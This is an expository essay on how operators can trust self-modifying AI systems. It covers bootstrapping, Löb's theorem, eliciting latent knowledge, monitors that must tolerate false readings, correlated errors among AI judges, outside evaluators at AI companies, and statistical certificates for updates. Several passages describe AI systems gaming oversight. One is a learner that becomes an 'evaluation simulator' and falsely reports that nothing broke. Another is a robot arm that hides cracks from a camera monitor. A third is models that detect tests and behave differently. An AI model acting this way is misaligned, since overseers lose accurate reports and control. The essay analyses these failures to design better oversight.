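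Roxanne does this every day, with different readings, and concludes that the gauge is always right. Vogel calls this *bootstrapping*. She will find a perfect match however bad the gauge is, because she never looks in the tank. Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the flaw isn't in generalising from many cases. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would be enough for her to "discover" that it was always right.

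A governor can bootstrap in the same way. Suppose it logs the trust estimate and the outcome for each job, but takes the outcomes from the sensor that records broken bottles as successes. The log will show high trust followed by success every month.

Some philosophers would defend Roxanne. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge works, her beliefs about the tank are justified, and so are her beliefs about the readings. Her conclusion follows from these by ordinary induction, so it is justified too. Vogel found this so implausible that he counted it against reliabilism. Alston accepted that circular arguments can justify their conclusions, but he saw that this is little help in practice. If crystal-ball gazing were reliable, we could use even its own record to show that it was. An operator who wants to know whether a governor works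 has the same problem. The reliabilist can only tell her that the log justifies her trust if the governor works.

Banning all such reasoning would make it hard to explain how we know anything. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that knowledge of reliability comes too easily on any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. But if we must always establish reliability first, we need another source to do it, and then another to check that one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would probably prefer some circularity to the conclusion that nobody knows anything. That is reasonable for perception or memory, which we cannot do without. There is little reason to accept circularity for a fuel gauge or a trust estimate, since Roxanne could use a dipstick and the shop could count its bottles.

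### A test that could not have failed

Titelbaum argues that Roxanne is conducting a *no-lose investigation*. She starts with no justification for believing the gauge is reliable, and she knows in advance that her readings will never give her a reason to think it unreliable. If reliabilism is true and she knows it, she also knows that the readings will justify her in believing the gauge is reliable, provided it is. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows this combination, apart from odd cases such as memory loss, because an investigation can support a claim only if it could also undermine it.

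Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people know that they are conscious seems perfectly reliable even though it could never show that they are not. Titelbaum replies that conscious people are already justified in believing that they are conscious and never lacked that justification beforehand, whereas Roxanne starts without any justification for her conclusion.

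Probability theory gives the same verdict on tests that cannot fail. By Bayes' rule, passing a test multiplies the odds that a governor is reliable by this ratio:

P(pass | reliable) / P(pass | unreliable)

If every governor passes, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however often the operator repeats the test.

Most self-checks are better than that because they detect some faults. Alvin Goldman made a similar point about vision in 1999. If our eyes were unreliable at random, we would notice because they would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs. Systematic errors would be much harder to notice. The same is true of errors in a governor's sensor.

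Suppose 10 per cent of governors have a faulty sensor, and half of these faults are random and half systematic. The self-check catches all of the random faults and none of the systematic ones. A governor that passes still has a 5.3 per cent chance of having a faulty sensor (0.05 / 0.95), however many times it repeats the check.

Circular evidence is weakest when someone already has reason to doubt its source. If the manager finds broken glass under a shelf on a day the sensor recorded no breakages, later readings from that sensor cannot remove the doubt. Meta-trust does not account for this. Its score can return from zero to full trust in 50 iterations, using the same internal signal throughout. That may be appropriate after a burst of bad data, but not after evidence that the signal is misleading.

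### Rewriting only on proof

A proof might avoid the weaknesses of a track record, because it does not depend on a sample of past cases. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its *utility function*, a numerical measure of how well it achieves its goal. A component called the proof searcher then looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it would increase utility.

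The proof must also show that continuing to search for a different rewrite would not be better, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. In a later survey, *2006* (2007), he notes that a program can contain axioms about its own code without circularity, and that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher if the machine has proved this would be an improvement.

This rule is much stricter than any trust score, but it may also block good changes, since the machine cannot make an improvement that it cannot prove. The proofs also depend on the axioms. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent needs prior probabilities before it can prove anything about its environment. He argues that these priors are arbitrary, so the agent's proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Suppose the shop robot's axioms state that the sensor records every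 breakage. The robot could then validly prove that an update reduces breakages when the update only reduces the number that the sensor records.

### Löb's theorem

There is a further difficulty if the governor has to prove that its own method of proof can be trusted. Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms that a program can list, together with rules for deriving theorems. Assume that T is consistent, so it never proves a contradiction, and that it contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Write □P for the sentence "T proves P". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions that standard theories of this kind satisfy:

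- *Necessitation*: if T proves P, then T proves □P.
- *Axiom K*: T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- *Axiom 4*: T proves □P → □□P.

Löb's theorem states that T can prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") only if T can already prove P itself.

The derivation uses a self-referring sentence S, which is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". A method due to Gödel produces such a sentence for any P. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of the following:

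1. S ↔ (□S → P), by the construction of S.
2. □S → □(□S → P), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom K.
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 by axiom K.
4. □S → □P, from line 3, because □S implies □□S by axiom 4.
5. □S → P, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. S, because line 1 makes S equivalent to line 5.
7. □S, from line 6 by necessitation.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

To prove that everything it proves is true, T would have to prove □P → P for every sentence P, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own soundness, even if it is sound.

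By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory with computable axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own soundness only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves every sentence. So if a governor reasoning in a theory that meets those conditions ever proves that theory sound, the operator learns that the theory is inconsistent.

### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used the theorem to pose a problem about self-modification. Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a faster successor that uses the same theory and rule.

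The agent knows that its successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe". To approve the successor, it has to get from there to the conclusion that b really is safe. It does not know which actions the successor will consider, so it needs this step for every b:

□(b is safe) → b is safe

Let T be the theory the agent reasons in. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that a given action is safe whenever T proves it safe, then T also proves that the action is safe. If T proved this implication for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including dropping a crate of bottles. The agent therefore cannot use such a proof to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

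Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, explains why delegating to a successor is harder than approving one action. The agent must affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make, yet it cannot affirm the soundness of its own present reasoning. It can still check a proof that a particular action is safe, so it would not need to affirm those judgements in advance if the successor had to submit a proof before each action. But then the agent could never hand over control completely. Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, which would let designers keep the proof checker fixed.

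Another solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. We can build a theory T₁ by adding to a base theory T₀ the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, then build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can prove that T₉ is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses T₉. But after ten replacements the agent uses T₀, and the series has no weaker theory left for its successor. A robot that replaced its governor every month would reach this point in less than a year.

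Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this loss of strength. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. But by Löb's theorem, no agent in either sequence can prove that its own theory is sound.

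One could also weaken the logic of belief itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. The logic KD45, for instance, assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction. This is equivalent to saying that if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true, and from that Löb's theorem derives the contradiction. The paper offers two weaker logics that let an agent reason consistently about its own beliefs, but they do not show that those beliefs are true.

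### Trusting future beliefs

Probabilities allow a milder form of self-trust. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), study a program called a *logical inductor*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. It revises the probabilities as it sees more theorems and has more time to compute. They prove that such a program comes to trust its own later probabilities. For a statement φ, the result is roughly:

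P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95

Even if the program currently gives φ a low probability, its probability for φ is at least 0.95 conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 0.95. Roughly speaking, the program acts as if its probabilities will change only for good reasons.

The theorem avoids paradox by giving the present program only limited-precision access to its later beliefs, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. Let φ be the statement "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the program supposes that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, then φ is false on that supposition, and the program gives it a very low probability. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the value could fall on either side, and the program gives φ a probability of about 0.5.

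This is a real achievement, but it does not provide what a governor needs. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it sets no date by which self-trust must be accurate. It covers a program that keeps running the same procedure, not one that retraining has altered. The program's beliefs also depend on a stream of theorems that it cannot influence. If those theorems came from a consistent theory with a false axiom, the program would come to believe the axiom and still trust its later beliefs. The shop robot with the faulty sensor is in much the same position, except that its own actions also affect the data it receives.

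In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the question of successors. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. They sketch preservation results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such a result could show that a property survives self-modification, but engineers would still have to show that the property was desirable, since an agent might also preserve a mistaken goal.

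### Asking the learner

Perhaps the governor could ask the learner whether it has broken anything. A model may well have information that its answers leave out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that simple probes can recover information about truth from their activations. Getting a model to report such information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

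They contrasted two models that training might produce. A *direct translator* reports what the model's internal state represents. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the evidence visible to them. If a bottle has broken out of sight, the direct translator reports that it broke, and the human simulator reports that the bottle is intact. The two give the same answers whenever the person can see everything relevant.

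Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem, using diagrams of cause and effect to represent the environment. Their main terms have precise meanings:

- A variable is *latent* for the developers if they cannot observe it directly. Their training objective cannot depend directly on such a variable.
- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of conditions if its behaviour is the best possible, by the training objective, under each of them.
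- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. It is *truthful* if it gives the actual value. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistake in good faith is honest but not truthful.
- A training strategy is *indifferent* between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may produce either of them.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. They consider only questions about the value of a variable.

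An *evaluator* scores the agent's answers by comparing them with its own best guesses. The main theorem assumes that the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong under some condition that training did not include. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent among all agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an *evaluation simulator* instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator gives the answers that the evaluator would accept.

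The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the evaluator is right, so we cannot tell from perfect training scores which goal an agent has. This is another case of two worlds with identical measurements. The two goals lead to different answers outside training, where the evaluator is wrong.

The theorem shows what may happen, and gives no probability. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, without mentioning indifference: no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. But a learning algorithm might favour one of the two agents even if both have perfect scores, for example because one is simpler to represent. Nobody knows in general which it would favour. The result therefore rules out a guarantee based on training scores alone, and leaves open how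 often honest agents emerge in practice.

A second theorem gives a stronger conclusion when the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Under some technical conditions, including that the answer affects nothing in the environment except the agent's score, every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose the shop's sensor misses every breakage of clear glass. After dropping a clear bottle, the arm scores highest by answering "nothing broke", and a capable arm will learn to give that answer. A sensor that failed unpredictably one time in ten would do less harm, because the arm's best guess about its reading would still be the truth.

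*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is, in the hope that the model will generalise to answering as it would for an ideal evaluator. The idea is sensible, but no ideal evaluator is used in training, so good scores under weaker ones cannot confirm that the model has extrapolated correctly. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback with methods that examine a model's internal workings. These methods might distinguish two agents that behave identically, provided that someone has independently checked what the internal measurements mean.

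### Certification by another system

None of these results prevents a different system from certifying the governor. Standard set theory proves that elementary arithmetic is consistent, although arithmetic cannot prove this about itself. Roxanne can test her gauge with a dipstick, and the shop can compare the arm's reports with a count of broken bottles.

The certifier does not have to be more capable than what it certifies in every way, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A small, fixed program could check proofs from a learner too complicated for anyone to understand, and engineers could try to verify that program once, before the learner starts. For claims that the learner cannot prove, statistical tests on independent data could replace proofs.

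Someone still has to trust the certifier, so the philosophers' regress remains. It is less troublesome if the certifier stays the same while the learner changes, because months of training cannot then make the certifier worse. A fixed certifier can still be wrong. Set theory's proof about arithmetic is only as reliable as set theory, and a dipstick may have the wrong markings, though driving the car does not change them.

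A certifier that shares the governor's source of information adds much less. If the shop installs a second governor, built by another company, that reads the same faulty sensor, both will miss every breakage the sensor fails to record, and their outputs will match. Similarly, if Roxanne's car had two fuel gauges connected to one float, comparing them could reveal a broken dial, but not a stuck float.

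## Measurements the learner cannot change

A dipstick's reading changes only if the amount of fuel in the tank changes, unlike the readings of two gauges on one float. A measurement like this is an *anchor*. It measures the property people care about, and the learner can change its value only by changing that property. For the shop robot, a hand count of broken bottles is an anchor as long as the arm cannot hide the pieces.

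### Three kinds of independence

Operators often ask for an "independent" check, but the word has at least three meanings:

- *Causal independence* means that the learner cannot alter the reading except by changing the property. An anchor has this by definition.
- *Statistical independence* means that the errors of one check are no more likely on the cases where another check is wrong.
- *Institutional independence* means that the people who take the measurement do not answer to the people they are measuring, whether for pay, access or permission to publish.

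A check can have one kind of independence without the others. Suppose the shop buys a second model from another company to judge from photographs of the shelf whether each bottle is intact. The second model stays frozen, and its maker has no ties to the arm's maker. But both companies trained their models on the same public photographs, in which bottles with hairline cracks are labeled "intact". So the arm shelves cracked bottles and the second model approves them. The check is institutionally independent, but it errs on the same bottles as the arm.

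The second model is also not fully causally independent of the arm. The arm cannot change the model's parameters, but it affects what the camera sees. If the verdicts count towards the arm's reward, the arm may learn to hide a crack in a bottle by turning that side to the wall. Freezing an instrument therefore does not make its readings reliable if the learner can still influence them.

Training can also make the errors of two instruments correlated when they were independent at the start. A weighing shelf and an optical sensor have unrelated faults, so tests before deployment may find that their errors rarely coincide. If the arm then earns its reward whenever both report success, it may learn to stand broken bottles upright so that neither instrument detects the damage, and their errors will start to coincide.

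People can also distort a measurement. When an assistant counts broken bottles by hand, the robot arm cannot change the count, but the count may still be too low if the assistant's manager earns a bonus based on the arm's record.

Sealed tests are meant to prevent the party being tested from influencing the result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that cannot see the prompts cannot train a model on them, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most capable systems are increasingly able to do this, and that they adjust their behaviour when they do.

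### How many false readings a monitor can tolerate

Anchors take a lot of resources, so it helps to know how many a governor needs. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works this out for a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances load between cells. The network uses *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor switches from the unverified learned controller to a simple, verified fallback controller when a cell gets close to overload.

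Guarantees for such designs usually depend on the monitor knowing the network's true state or making only random errors. But many of its readings come from customers' phones, and someone could deliberately corrupt them. A phone cannot falsify the readings that come from counters inside the base stations.

A system is *observable* if its readings over a period determine its state, and *k-sparse observable* if they still do so whichever k measurement channels are removed. Some monitors intervene only once the network has left a preset range of comfortable states. Al-Eryani proves that, with noiseless readings and no delay in switching, such a monitor can guarantee safety against false values on any q channels if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable.

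The number doubles for the same reason that a vote needs a majority. If any two of five thermometers in a room may be wrong, the other three still agree, and a wrong temperature gets at most two votes. With four thermometers, two could show 20 degrees and two 25, and nobody could tell which pair was right. The channels in a network measure different things, so votes can't be counted, and the theorem's condition is instead based on what the remaining channels can determine.

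The *budget*, written q*, is the largest q for which the condition holds. Al-Eryani's main example, a ring of six cells with six channels from phones and two base-station counters, has a budget of 1. If more than one channel is false, a safe network and an overloaded one can produce identical readings. A monitor can still prevent overload by switching to the fallback whenever *any* state that fits the readings is too close to the limit. In a simulation with two false channels, this kept every cell within its limit, but the monitor removed the learned controller at step 13. The choice is again between false approvals and false refusals, and anyone who can falsify enough readings can force refusals at will.

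Adding a third counter raises the budget to 6, so every phone channel may be wrong at once. The budget would be only 2 if any channel could be false, but in this network only the phone channels can be, and the three counters are enough to determine its state without them. A few well-chosen anchors can therefore make all the untrusted readings unnecessary, though they are hard to choose by intuition. With two counters, placing them in neighbouring cells gave a budget of 2 and placing them as far apart as possible gave 1, but another network could reverse this.

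Two further results weaken the requirement. A monitor needs to determine only the part of the state that matters for safety. The original network's budget rises from 1 to 2 if the operator cares about overload in one particular cell, and to 3 if the operator cares only about total load. The theorem's "only if" half also assumes that the learned controller can steer the network into the states that the monitor would miss, which it could not do with controls on just one or two of the six cells. Limiting a learner's actions may therefore compensate for gaps in a monitor's measurements.

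### Trust computed from messages alone

Some proposals for governing groups of agents score each agent by how well its reports match what the other agents expect. Every input to this score is a message that false readings can influence. Al-Eryani's proposition is that trust computed only from agents' messages, and from models of those agents, has a budget of zero. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it holds no matter how well the score detects honest faults.

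Al-Eryani built a score of this kind for five agents that read overlapping sets of channels, and ran it while some of the readings were false. Every agent reported the correct inference from what it had seen, so the reports stayed consistent. The network left its safe set at step 16. The lowest trust weight any agent received during the run was 0.48.

As a control, Al-Eryani altered one agent's report to make it wrong, and that agent's weight fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The score therefore detected disagreement, but it failed in the main run because the agents agreed on a mistake.

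A weight of 0.48 is well below 1.00, and a governor that acted on any weight below 0.5 would have reacted at some point. Al-Eryani gives no weights for an undisturbed run, so it is hard to say how unusual 0.48 would have looked. The proposition does not depend on this figure, but it does affect the proof by Nipu and colleagues, because it implies that at least some of the informative checks they assume must draw on something other than the agents' messages.

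These results assume the worst case, an attacker who can write any value on a channel. A learner in ordinary training does not have that control, and it may never reach a state in which the readings mislead. In a closer model, the learner partly arranges the conditions, and the channel measures them accurately. Al-Eryani represents this by limiting how far each reading can be pushed. The reference network tolerated a push of about 0.13 on all six phone channels together, on a scale where 1 is overload, and failed at a push of 1.

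The evidence comes from one author's simulations, mostly of a simplified six-cell network, and the code is not yet public. The calculated budget is also sensitive to small errors when engineers have to estimate the network's behaviour from data. An error of about 0.14 per cent in the estimated model raised the budget from 1 to 3, because invisible states then appeared barely visible. Al-Eryani's remedy is to count a state as visible only if it shows up by more than a stated margin.

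Accurate readings do not guarantee a safe outcome. When phones placed real extra load on one cell, the monitor measured it accurately and correctly switched to the fallback controller. That controller handled 2 extra sessions per period but failed at 5 because it was not powerful enough.

### When two monitors make the same mistake

Operators who cannot afford an anchor often add a second monitor. How much it helps depends on *common-cause errors*, which two monitors make together because they share data, design or inputs. If each monitor misses a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

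P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

For two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of faults, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an operator who assumed independence would underestimate the missed faults by a factor of 5.5.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together, and the experimenters ran them on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than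 independence would predict.

Language models share much more than a specification, because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time.

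*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend, in which models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and switching to a different type of network may not be enough to restore diversity. If the trend continues, replacing two weak monitors with two strong ones would reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that both monitors make.

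#### Nine judges

More recent work measures what this does to panels of models that vote on whether an answer is correct. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the size of the panel and φ the average correlation:

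n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same φ, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and its best single member on 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

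Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided, and nine models could share a defensible reading that most people rejected. Kohli found that difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall from 94 per cent. But this measure would miss sentences that are hard for models and easy for people.

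Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than the other only if they ignored the shared errors.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are built specifically for grading, and found that errors were also correlated across the two kinds. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training, overly literal reading and inconsistent human grades.

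### What an anchor costs

Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which an operator can use to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. Cheaper monitors can then be checked against these examples. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the amount of ground truth needed by more than half.

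To see what ground truth costs, suppose the shop inspects 300 randomly chosen jobs and finds no breakage. If the arm's true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean inspections in a row would be about 5 per cent. After 300 clean inspections, the shop can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 clean inspections. The calculation assumes that inspectors catch every breakage. If they miss a fifth of them, the same 300 inspections support a limit of about 1.25 per cent.

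Like the record of the phone-packing robots, the result covers only the version tested. At three minutes per inspection, 300 inspections take 15 hours. Repeating them after every update would take 780 hours a year for an arm that updates weekly and 5,475 for one that updates daily, which is the work of about three full-time employees.

The alternative is to limit how much each update can have changed. Suppose the old and new versions would handle all but a fraction d of jobs identically. The new version can fail on a job only if the old one would have failed too or if the job is among those that changed:

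new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

If d is 2 per cent, the limit rises from 1 to 3 per cent. A computer can estimate d by running both versions on recorded situations and comparing their choices, so nobody has to judge outcomes. But after ten such updates the limit reaches 21 per cent.

The shop can do better by inspecting only the jobs that changed. If thirty inspections find no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the new version fails on no more than about 9.5 per cent of those jobs. They make up only 2 per cent of all jobs, so they add at most 0.19 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This keeps the limit near 1.2 per cent with a tenth of the inspections, but the shop can be only 90 per cent confident that both of its estimates hold, and repeated testing over many updates will lower that confidence further.

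This works best when each job is independent of the others. In a long task, one different movement can lead the arm into situations that the old version never met, so the recordings will not contain them. Tests of AI systems have a similar weakness. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested. A random sample of real jobs avoids this problem for current conditions, but the shop needs a new sample if it changes its glass supplier.

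### Outcomes that nobody can judge

These calculations assume that somebody can recognise a failure, and more inspectors do not help if none of them can. Anyone can see a broken bottle, but few people could tell whether a long legal analysis has missed the decisive precedent, and perhaps nobody could tell whether an AI system picked the best of ten research projects when the other nine were never carried out.

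Replacing a measurement the learner cannot change with another model's judgment is risky because the two models can share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar, while people rely more on AI oversight as those mistakes become harder to spot. A panel of model judges may then agree most confidently on the cases where no person can correct it.

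Even when people cannot fully judge a learner's work, operators can measure part of it in ways the learner cannot change. They can plant cases with known answers among the real ones, which works if the learner cannot tell them apart. They can have people check the individual steps of an argument, although every step may look sound while the argument overlooks something important. For forecasts, they can wait for the outcome, but a learner that updates every week will have changed many times before a one-year forecast comes due. Each method leaves some failures unmeasured, and a trust estimate can track those only if they happen to occur alongside failures that people can see.

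### Outside evaluators at AI companies

How much AI speeds up AI research is hard to judge, and recent attempts to measure it show how the kinds of independence differ in practice. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. The figure is not institutionally independent, and unless the rating model stays fixed, it could rise because a new model grades the same work differently.

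Staff opinion is not a much better measure. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey on the use of the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

METR then examined internal data and interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. METR accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted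 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so full access did not give METR a fixed reference point.

In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help competitors go faster and increase the risks. That is a serious reason, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement. In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

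This assessment began before September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this choice alongside an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. In October, six METR employees received access to Anthropic's internal systems, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

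OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of the pledge. The projects are short pilots that limit which employees the evaluators may talk to, and none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

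## Statistical certificates for each change

A test result covers only the version tested, so one way to govern a learner that keeps training is to test every change before it takes effect. The learner may propose any change, and a separate test compares the proposed version with the one in use. The change takes effect only if the evidence for it is strong enough.

A change that passes receives a *certificate*, which states that the change meets a given test and lists the claim's assumptions and error rate. The error rate does not depend on how the proposal arose. If the test counts the bottles the shop robot breaks in fresh jobs, a bad new grip has the same small chance of passing whether it came from sound training, a faulty sensor or luck.

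### One error budget for many changes

An ordinary significance test controls the error of a single decision. At the 5 per cent level, it approves a useless or harmful change at most 5 per cent of the time. Suppose training proposes 100 such changes, and independent tests each err at the full 5 per cent. The chance of at least one wrong approval is then:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A robot that proposes one update a day would reach 100 proposals in just over three months, and later training builds on each update that was wrongly approved.

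The remedy is to fix one error budget for the learner's whole life and divide it among the tests. With a budget of 0.05, the test of change k can run at the level:

α(k) = 0.05 · 6 / (π² · k²)

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so these levels add up to 0.05 over an unlimited number of changes. The first change gets 0.0304 and the tenth gets 0.0003. The chance of at least one wrong approval cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the tests are independent, so it stays at or below 5 per cent. The operator has to count every test, including failed ones. Otherwise the learner could resubmit a useless change until it passed by luck.

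### Looking at the data continuously

Ordinary tests also require the operator to choose the sample size in advance. If a manager recalculates the result after every job and stops as soon as it looks significant, a useless change gets a new chance to pass each time. If the manager keeps checking for long enough, the change will almost certainly pass. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate no matter how often the manager checks.

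Such a test works like a series of bets. The shop runs the old and new versions on matching jobs. Let X be 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they do equally well. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets a fraction λ of the current total on the new version each time, so that the total after n jobs is:

E(n) = E(n−1) · (1 + λ · X(n))

If the new version is no better than the old one, X averages zero or less whatever has happened so far, and the gambler's expected total never rises. *Ville's inequality* applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average:

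P(E(n) ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

A gambler who starts with £1 and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at £20 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible without favourable odds.

The inequality covers every n at once, so the manager can check the total after each job and approve the change as soon as it reaches 1/α. For the first change, 1/α is about 33. With λ at 0.2, the total reaches that level after 20 jobs on which only the new version succeeds, if there are none on which only the old one does. The tenth change would need 45 such jobs.

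### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, combine these tools into a procedure for self-improving systems. A statistical test takes the place of the formal proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed before each rewrite. The procedure has five steps:

1. A proposer generates candidate versions by any method and may screen them on development data.
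2. The system selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule, the sampling rule and the test.
3. It reserves a share α(k) of the error budget before it sees any test results.
4. It scores both versions on newly sampled cases. If the candidate passes at level α(k), the system installs it, and otherwise keeps the current version.
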